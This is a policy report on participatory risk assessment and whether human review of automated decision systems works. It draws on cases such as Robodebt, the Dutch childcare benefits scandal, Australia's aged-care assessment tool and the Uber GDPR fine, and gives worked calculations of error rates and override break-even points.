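# Participatory risk assessment when AI decisions cannot be effectively overseen

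## Automated decisions, human review and the people affected

Public bodies and companies use software to decide, or largely decide, who receives a benefit, a job, home care or a visit from an investigator. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision about a person, or produces the score or recommendation on which the decision is based. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and deployers often rely on a human reviewer to catch the system's errors. Participatory risk assessment means working out, with the people affected by the decisions, whom a system may harm, how badly, and what to do about it. It matters most where the reviewer cannot catch the errors or there is no reviewer. Two welfare scandals, one Dutch and one Australian, illustrate how large the harm can be.

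### Two welfare scandals

The Dutch government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits, in order to find fraud. According to O'Sullivan's *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (2026), the government presented the scoring as an objective replacement for officials' discretion, yet the system treated dual nationality and a low income as signs of deceit. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families went into debt and some fell into poverty. Most of the accused parents were migrants or the children of migrants, which officials could presumably have noticed without understanding the algorithm, by keeping count of whom they accused. The risk profiles became public only in 2019, and the government resigned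 over the affair in 2021.

Australia's Robodebt, a scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits, caused large-scale harm without machine learning. It ran on fixed rules that a government inquiry called "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Department of Human Services compared the income that recipients had declared each fortnight with the totals that their employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, the recipient had to explain the difference online. If the recipient gave no explanation or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit.

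Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have had undeclared pay during the 13 fortnights on benefits.

Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand, checking the file and asking the employer for details where necessary. After September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found "no meaningful human intervention" in the calculation and notification of debts during this online phase (quoted in AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023).

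Officials had plenty of signs that income averaging was a problem. According to the overview of the Commission's findings, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), government lawyers pointed out in 2014 that the law tied benefits to actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so it was predictable that most debts would rest on unchecked averages. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. It had not consulted any outside body with an interest in welfare or tested the screens on users.

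The people harmed spoke up quickly, and their stories filled the media in December 2016. That month the Australian Council of Social Services, the peak body for community services, wrote to the minister that averaging income produced wrong debts, that people could not recover payslips from years back, and that debt collection often began without warning. According to the Commission, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. Ministers attacked the critics instead. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because an average did not prove what a person had actually earned, but the department corrected only those cases and carried on with the rest. It took two Federal Court cases to change the government's position. On 19 November 2019, almost three years after the letter, it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income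 alone.

The government later repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. New evidence from the Commission then reopened a settled class action. In June 2026, Beach (2026) approved a second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, which adds A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). Claimants have not yet been paid, but payments should begin by the end of 2026 (Department of Social Services, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). The government had expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

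### Who decides and who signs

The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists five points in a decision where software can be used, from establishing facts to making the decision outright. Three arrangements matter for judging human review.

Under full automation the result reaches the person with nobody in between, as the debts did in Robodebt's online phase.

Under the second arrangement the software recommends and a person signs. Police in Durham, England, adopted a tool of this kind in 2017. It sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation. In practice they frequently followed the tool, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recounts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If a reviewer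 accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to an automated one, and the EDPS advises deployers to presume automation wherever reviewers lean heavily on recommendations. A deployer delegates a decision, then, when it lets the system's output settle the matter, whether or not a person formally signs. (Courts and legislators draw the line in their own ways.)

Under the third, a score only triggers an investigation. Amsterdam built such a system, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for closer scrutiny. The investigation itself burdens applicants, including those it clears, although this seems the mildest of the three because a human investigator makes the finding. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam's officials can demand bank records and in some cases visit a home unannounced, and that payments may be late in the meantime.

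All these arrangements involve four roles. The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people, though one organisation can do both. The reviewer looks at the system's outputs and may override them, which means replacing them with different ones. The affected person experiences the consequences. Affected groups include more than the applicants. If someone is refused home care, for example, their daughter may have to do the washing and cooking, even though she has never seen the system.

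Human oversight means that a person monitors a system's outputs and can correct or stop them. Having it in place is little evidence that it works well. The EDPS calls oversight "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This report also requires a test showing that it prevents more harm than it adds. Reviewers can add harm by overriding correct outputs. They also let errors through, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

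### Kinds of error and base rates

A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags or selects, and a false negative is a person it wrongly passes over. Which error harms the person depends on what the system selects people for. In fraud detection, a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion, while a false negative costs the treasury money. In a system that selects people for care, a false negative leaves someone without the help they need, while a false positive costs money. An instruction to "minimise false positives" would therefore protect people in fraud detection but could hurt people who need care.

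How far a flag can be trusted depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who have what the system looks for. The Participation Council, a committee of Amsterdam benefit recipients and their advocates, put the share of fraudulent welfare applications at around 3% when it objected to Smart Check. At that rate, 10,000 applications would include 300 fraudulent ones. A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants would flag 270 of those 300, along with 970 of the 9,700 honest applications, so 78% of the 1,240 flagged applicants would have done nothing wrong. If the base rate were 30%, the same detector would flag 2,700 fraudulent and 700 honest applications, and only 21% of its flags would be false.

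Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. At a base rate of 3%, this detector gets 1,000 cases wrong, or 10%, while a useless rule that flagged nobody would get only 3% wrong. Human selection faces the same difficulty. When Amsterdam's caseworkers chose whom to investigate, more than half of the investigations of applications found no evidence of wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's account. A fair judgement of a system therefore compares its errors with those of the procedure it would replace, counted in the same way.

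### What participation can mean

In the 2023 policy brief *Democratizing AI*, Michele Gilman defines public participation as measures that give the people most likely to be affected influence over a system's design and deployment, "including decision-making power". In practice, deployers use the term for much less than that, so it helps to distinguish four levels of participation.

At the lowest level of participation, people are informed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments state on their websites where they automate decisions and explain in plain language how the process works. This lets people object, though only to something that already exists. At the next level, the deployer consults people but keeps the decision. The Commission also recommended consulting peak advocacy bodies before any project that modifies the social security system.

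Participants have more power than in consultation when they share the decision, for instance by voting alongside officials on whether a system goes ahead. A veto gives them still more power, letting them stop a system, or part of it such as a particular variable, even when officials want to proceed.

Amsterdam's experience falls between these levels because the Participation Council could influence how Smart Check worked but had no power over whether it would run. After consulting the council, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to discontinue the experiment, but the city went on to test the system anyway. Gilman warns that officials can use participation as "window dressing" for policies they already prefer, and asks deployers to say from the start which decisions the public can still affect. If Amsterdam had said at the start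 that the council could change the variables but not stop the project, the council could at least have decided whether to take part on those terms.

One reason to involve affected people is that they know things the deployer does not. Gilman describes a food-service worker who lost his job in the pandemic and had to prove his identity through a state website that did not fully work on a smartphone. A smartphone was his only way online, as it is for a third of people on low incomes. Anyone in his position could have pointed out the problem in a first meeting. Robodebt's recipients likewise knew that employers close down and that people throw payslips away (the department had told them on its own website to keep payslips for only six months).

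There is fair evidence that such knowledge improves decisions, but Gilman draws it mostly from environmental policy and anti-poverty programmes, so applying it to software is an inference, though a reasonable one. Robodebt also suggests a limit to what such knowledge can achieve. Government lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014 and the welfare council's letter set out the practical problems in 2016, so telling the government more after that would probably have changed little.

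The other reason for participation is that people have a claim to a say in what is done to them, even if nobody learns anything from it. Gilman considers participation a democratic right that requires no knowledge of how to build an algorithm. The claim seems strongest when one party benefits and another is harmed. O'Sullivan points out that in the Dutch case, the state benefited from correct accusations while the falsely accused bore all the harm of wrong ones.

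The two reasons can lead to different designs. If the aim is to gather knowledge, a deployer can pick a few well-informed people and stop when it hears nothing new. If people have a claim to a say, it matters whom the participants represent and whether their answer is binding. Those who favour a weaker role for participants are right that others also have a stake, including taxpayers and applicants whom a faster system would serve sooner. Smart Check's project manager doubted that the council would ever have approved the system, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. That may be so, but a long and bad experience of benefit investigations is also evidence about them.

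### A home-care agency

In an invented example, an agency decides 20,000 applications for home care a year. Before any caseworker looks at the results, its system grants 16,000 applications, 400 of them wrongly, and refuses 4,000, 600 of them wrongly.

| System's output | Entitled to care | Not entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 15,600 | 400 | 16,000 |
| Refuse | 600 | 3,400 | 4,000 |
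| Total | 16,200 | 3,800 | 20,000 |

In total, 1,000 outputs are wrong, or 5%, so the agency could truthfully advertise the system as right 95% of the time. But refusals are wrong more often than grants. Of the 4,000 refusals, 600 are wrong, or 15%, compared with 2.5% of grants. The 400 wrong grants (false positives) cost the agency money, while the 600 wrong refusals (false negatives) deny people help with washing, dressing or eating that they are entitled to.

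One minority group makes up 10% of applicants, or 2,000 people. If wrong refusals were spread evenly, about 60 of the 600 would fall on this group. If 180 did, and other applicants had 120 fewer, every number in the table would stay the same. The agency would have to count wrong refusals by group to detect the difference.

The agency first tests whether its caseworkers catch these errors, establishes what the law allows, and decides whether to delegate the decision. If it proceeds, it chooses participants from the affected groups, assesses the risks with them, and decides how binding their findings will be. After launch, the agency and the participants monitor the system together. If the agency refuses to act on what they find, outsiders can challenge it through audits, complaints and the courts.

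## Testing whether human review catches errors

Suppose the home-care agency has its caseworkers review all 20,000 outputs before any letter goes out. Applicants benefit only if the caseworkers prevent more harm than they add. The agency therefore needs to know how many of the 1,000 wrong outputs its caseworkers catch and how many of the 19,000 correct ones they overturn, which it can't infer from their qualifications.

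*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that oversight can achieve, from easiest to hardest. First, a person can take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Second, a person can spot individual wrong outputs and override them, which is the job of a caseworker at the agency. Third, the person and the system together can do better than either would alone, which requires the reviewer to leave correct outputs unchanged as well as fix the wrong ones.

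### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer corrects an error only if she doubts the output, has the time and information to check it, has the authority to change it, and is willing to do so.

Automation bias can keep reviewers from doubting a wrong AI suggestion. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a classification suggested by an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists dropped from about 80% to 20%. All of them could see the mammograms, so a lack of information cannot explain the drop.

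Explanations of the output don't reliably help reviewers catch errors. In a 2021 experiment, also described in the EDPS's paper, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants based on patient descriptions. They chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation. Rare errors are also harder to catch, because people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails visibly. At the agency, a caseworker who accepts every output is right 95% of the time and gets little practice in disagreeing.

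Reviewers also need enough time. Five caseworkers with 1,600 working hours a year each have 24 minutes per case, which may be enough to read a file but probably not to ring the applicant, her daughter and her doctor as well. Even with enough time, a caseworker who sees only the data the system used can notice that it weighed them oddly, but not that the form left out the applicant's falls at night. In Robodebt, nobody could have told whether an average was wrong without the payslips. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that employers install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task".

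Some reviewers see errors but cannot act on them. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Software can also take away authority that the law gives officials, even when an organisation chart shows them as the decision-makers. In 2022 Australia changed its law to give officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payment. Nobody built that step into the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically, and officials did not exercise the discretion either, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while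 advising on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

Overriding a system can be risky for reviewers even when they have the formal authority to do it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change the category. According to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Reviewers elsewhere may avoid overriding a system because they would look bad if it turned out to be right.

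Finally, reviewers who override AI recommendations bring their own preferences to the decision. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some participants received recommendations from one of two AI systems, one of which was designed to reduce bias, and others received none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) provides field evidence that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk score. A deployer that only counts overrides would not detect these preferences.

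Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, concludes from such evidence that oversight rules can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

### When reviewers do catch errors

The best counter-evidence comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there hear a report of suspected abuse or neglect, see a risk score from 1 to 20, and decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural test in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They found that screeners were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

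*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) covers four years of decisions in the same setting. The gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9% with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20% had the county followed the algorithm alone. The screeners' overrides therefore reduced a disparity, whereas the Kentucky judges' overrides added to one, but a smaller gap does not show that more of the decisions were correct.

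The main difference from the radiologists seems to be that the screeners had information the system lacked. The score came from administrative records, while the screeners had also heard the caller describe what was happening to the child. They had also made these decisions without a score before the county introduced it, and they could override it. This doesn't prove which factor mattered most, because nobody assigned the factors at random. But a deployer that wants its reviewers to catch errors should probably start by giving them information the system lacks, for example by having them talk with the applicant.

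Training may help as well. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

### The break-even condition

Write *e* for the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* for the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* for the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review turns a fraction *h·e* of all cases from wrong to right and a fraction *f·(1−e)* from right to wrong. It reduces the number of errors only if

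*h·e > f·(1−e)*

At the agency, the error rate *e* is 5%. Suppose caseworkers catch 20% of errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct outputs. They then correct 200 of the 1,000 errors but introduce 380 new ones among the 19,000 correct outputs, raising the total to 1,180. To break even, they would have to catch 38% of errors (0.02 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05), because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one.

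When a decision has only two possible outcomes, as here, each override either corrects an error or creates one. Review therefore reduces errors if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. At the agency, 200 of the 580 overrides (34%) are right.

The break-even point is much higher for grants than for refusals, which the total does not show. Of the 16,000 grants, 2.5% are wrong, so at *f* = 2% caseworkers would have to catch 78% of the wrong grants to break even. Of the 4,000 refusals, 15% are wrong, and the break-even point is about 11%. If the agency sends only refusals to its caseworkers, their review reduces the number of wrong decisions, even with no change in their habits.

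The two errors also differ in cost. Let *c* be the average cost of an error that reviewers catch and *d* the average cost of an error that they add. Review reduces harm if

*h·e·c > f·(1−e)·d*

The table assumes that a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong grant, and that *h* = 20% and *f* = 2% for both kinds of output.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | All errors | Weighted harm |
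|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| Review of every output | 792 | 388 | 1,180 | 4,348 |
| Review of refusals only | 480 | 468 | 948 | 2,868 |

Weighting makes full review look worse, because most errors that caseworkers add are wrong refusals. The break-even point for *h* rises from 38% to about 48%. If caseworkers see only refusals, each error they catch has a weight of five and each error they add has a weight of one, so they would need to catch little more than 2% to break even. The factor of five is an assumption, and people who have gone without care would have good reason to want a say in setting it.

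### The tests and what they can show

A seeded-error test places known errors among a reviewer's normal cases and counts how many she catches. Airports use a version called Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she found them. The EDPS recommends it to keep people alert, but the record of hits and misses also measures how often they catch the errors.

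The agency could take old cases whose right answer is well established, for instance because an expert panel re-examined them, and change the names. It would attach an incorrect AI output to each one and add them to the ordinary queue over several months. Caseworkers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Someone must intercept the results so that they never reach a real applicant's record.

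Suppose the caseworkers catch 20 of 100 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 13% to 29%. The upper end is well below the 38% the agency needs, so if *f* is 2%, reviewing every output adds errors and a bigger test would waste money. The lower end is above the 11% needed for refusals, so the same test also supports keeping review for refusals, provided that caseworkers catch wrong refusals at about the same rate as other errors. Seeding the two kinds of error separately would check this.

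This result depends on *f*, the share of correct outputs that caseworkers wrongly overturn. If *f* were only 1%, the break-even catch rate would fall to 19% and the test could not show whether review adds or removes errors. The agency therefore also has to seed correct outputs, or have a panel check ordinary ones, and it needs many more of these than seeded errors because wrongful overrides are rare. If caseworkers overturned 40 of 2,000 correct outputs, the agency could estimate from the two samples that full review adds roughly 40 to 320 errors a year.

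Seeding, or planting known errors among the cases reviewers check, can only test for errors that someone has thought of. Seeds taken from cases that applicants won on appeal over-represent people with the energy to appeal. Affected people may know of errors that never reached a tribunal, such as a refusal that assumed help from a daughter who had moved away. If seeds are too frequent, reviewers become more alert than usual, and the test overstates how well they normally catch errors.

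Override rates are easier for deployers to get, but also easier to misread. The rate equals *h·e + f·(1−e)*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *h* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct outputs they overturn. Very different situations can therefore produce the same rate. If one agency's system is wrong in 1% of cases and its reviewers catch every error, while another's is wrong in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch one error in five, both agencies have an override rate of 1%, provided that neither's reviewers overturn any correct outputs. External auditors found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system is good and officers are careful, or that officers rarely think about the recommendations.

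A panel can learn much more by checking the overrides. It takes a sample of cases in which the reviewer and the system disagreed and decides them afresh, without knowing which answer was the reviewer's. If the reviewer was right in 69 of 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 41%, which is below one half, so review is adding errors. This is perhaps the easiest way to find out whether review does good or harm, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers let through. Breaking the sample down by reviewer and applicant group can also reveal selective overriding.

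Time per case can show that reviews are too short to be thorough. If opening the attachments takes three minutes and the typical review lasts forty seconds, the caseworkers are not reading the attachments. A long review proves little, since the caseworker may have been looking for reasons to agree with the AI or taking a break.

To find the cause of a failure, the agency can compare its caseworkers with colleagues who do not see the output. It assigns cases at random to the two groups and checks both groups' decisions against a panel's answer. If, on 100 wrong refusals, the colleagues reach the right answer in 70 and the caseworkers who see the output in only 20, the output is pulling people away from what they would otherwise have decided. The agency could then have caseworkers write down their own view before they see the output, as some radiology departments do. If both groups get only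 20 right, hiding the output would not help. The file probably lacks the information they need, and caseworkers will have to talk to the applicant. The comparison is expensive because staff decide many cases twice, but unlike the other tests, it shows whether people would do better without the system.

An obvious remedy for weak review is to add a second reviewer. The EDPS describes two forms of this "four-eyes principle", in which the second person either checks the first one's decision or judges the case independently. The break-even condition shows that the rule for combining their views matters more than having a second reviewer. Suppose two agency caseworkers judge independently, each catching 20% of errors and wrongly overturning 2% of correct outputs, as before. If either can override alone, together they catch 36% of errors but wrongly overturn almost 4% of correct outputs, leaving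 about 1,390 errors. If both must agree, they catch only 4% of errors and overturn almost no correct outputs, leaving about 970. In practice, two colleagues with the same file and the same manager will not be independent, so adding the second would make less difference than these figures suggest.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australian law has removed the reviewer's power to override. Since 1 November 2025, trained assessors have interviewed older people who apply for Support at Home, the national home-care programme, and entered their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the national auditor (ANAO), describes a "rules-based algorithm" that then places people in funding levels. A separate algorithm sets their priority.

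The result places a person at one of eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change the amount by A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an expert analysis in Hindustan Times. The tool combines 11 validated instruments, each with its own error rate. Its designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support particular answers call for, and the analysis found no public evidence that the results predict the services people turn out to need.

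Human "assessment delegates" formally decide the classification under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, but they must use the methods that the rules prescribe, according to internal notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). A delegate who thinks the result is wrong has no lawful way to replace it. An override was promised in early guidance, but the government removed it before launch. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports on a Senate hearing where Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for. Senators learned there that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

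The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, responded in Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" first, as Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. It does, so assessors can prevent errors caused by a badly completed form. But if the form is right and the algorithm weighs the answers badly, an assessor could obtain the right level only by misdescribing the person. The same limit applies to a function the department added later, which lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment but not overrule the result. Critics call it a "workaround", according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

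Applicants can ask the department for a review, and many more of them now do. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests since November 2025, against 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. If the 989 run to early June, that is about ten times as many a month. By then the department had finalised 606. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, applicants had withdrawn 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. (These add up to 541, which leaves 65 unexplained.)

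Of the 224 requests that ended in a ruling on the decision itself, 59% succeeded. This is a bad sign, but it is not the error rate across all assessments, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. At the previous year's pace of over 200,000 assessments, the 989 requests would come from less than 1% of the people assessed, and some applicants with a wrong result may be too exhausted to ask.

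The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into automated aged care assessments in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it. His report of 26 October found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments that informed later changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. There had been no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment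 algorithm unfair*. The department had also failed to check whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their role requires, which matters if assessors are to have the final say.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the classifications were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint in his report, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. It rightly warns against treating the complaint as a statistic. The Ombudsman did conclude that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system is "in fact fair and consistent" (quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). He made ten recommendations, including a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when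 a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, had already introduced a similar bill. It would let qualified assessors change the result, require notices to explain how the department used the tool, and give a right to reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who disputes the result. The campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* states that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house, though a campaign is not the best source for this.

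In its interim report, a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the algorithms at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government has not agreed to this change, so assessors still cannot override. The department "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation and referred to its narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

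Whether letting assessors override the tool would reduce errors depends on the same three quantities as at the home-care agency, and nobody has published any of them for this tool. The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited funds consistently. In effect, it worries that assessors would overturn too many correct results, while its critics assume that assessors would catch enough wrong ones. Both could be right about different applicants. For example, the tool repeatedly failed to identify people with motor neurone disease as urgent cases, and they received a separate priority pathway in June 2026.

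Without waiting for Parliament, the department could test whether assessors catch the algorithm's errors. Assessors could record the level they would choose before they see the algorithm's result. An independent clinical panel could then reassess a random sample of cases, plus a larger sample of those where the assessor and the algorithm disagree. Because there are eight levels rather than two outcomes, the panel would have to score how far the assessor's and the algorithm's choices were above or below its own. No applicant's funding would change during the test. After a few months, Parliament would know whether assessors tend to be right when they disagree with the algorithm, and for which applicants.

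## What the law allows and whom it requires deployers to consult

The law gives Australia's aged care assessors no power to override the algorithm. If the home-care agency's tests show that caseworkers add more errors than they remove, the agency may want to let the system decide alone, but the law may forbid that. The agency also needs to know whether it must hear from applicants before launch or only when one of them objects to a decision.

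Most of the laws below set out in detail what is allowed but impose only weak duties to consult. The strongest duty to consult protects people who work through apps. People who depend on benefits or care are mostly consulted only if the deployer considers it appropriate.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers any software that handles personal data, so it would apply to fixed rules like Robodebt's as well as to machine learning. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators treat this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

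A deployer may leave the decision to a machine only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the deployer relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must set out its own suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

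If the home-care agency were in the EU, it would probably need such a law. It has no contract with applicants that makes automatic refusals necessary, and applicants can hardly consent freely if the alternative is going without help with washing.

It is harder to say how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Uber had removed four drivers for alleged fraud, and two employees of its risk team had to agree on each removal. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. Two years later the court of appeal disagreed and found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", in the words of Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

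SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. A benefits office that nearly always follows a risk score may therefore come under Article 22 even though an official signs each letter.

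In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidance on human intervention. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when a case calls for it.

None of these legal tests depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. A court would probably consider the home-care agency's caseworkers meaningfully involved because they read the files and often disagree with the system, even if their review adds more errors than it removes. A lawyer's opinion that review is "meaningful" therefore cannot replace testing whether it reduces errors.

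Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. Its examples include systematic automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal effects. Under Article 35(9), the deployer must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. This wording gives deployers a lot of discretion over whether to consult. But guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 say that a deployer should document why it did not seek people's views, or why it decided against them. Someone who suspects that an agency consulted nobody can start by asking for that document.

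In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning the individual right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let a deployer decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision, and was still pending in August 2026.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 under these rules. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 French drivers. Because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, the GDPR made the AP responsible for the investigation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts that the AP dealt with the complaint in parts, fining Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024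 for transferring their data outside the EU, before it ruled on the deactivation of their accounts.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or customer ratings were too low. If ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that these were fully automated decisions, which the GDPR prohibits, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped both violations.

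Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that what the software treated as signs of fraud included taking an unnecessary detour that might inflate the fare and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. A driver would know if a closed road had caused the detour, but nobody asked drivers before suspending them, so that knowledge could only help afterwards.

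Uber "strongly" disagrees with the decision. It told Sterling that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivation for low ratings. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

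Uber's records from those years should settle the factual dispute over permanent deactivation. The argument that drivers could dispute a suspension seems weaker. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the AP accepts that human review can make such a process lawful, but only if the review is effective and can change the outcome. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first. A driver whose suspension is reviewed two days later has still lost two days' fares. The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year and one reason, so it does not show how many drivers lost income over suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total.

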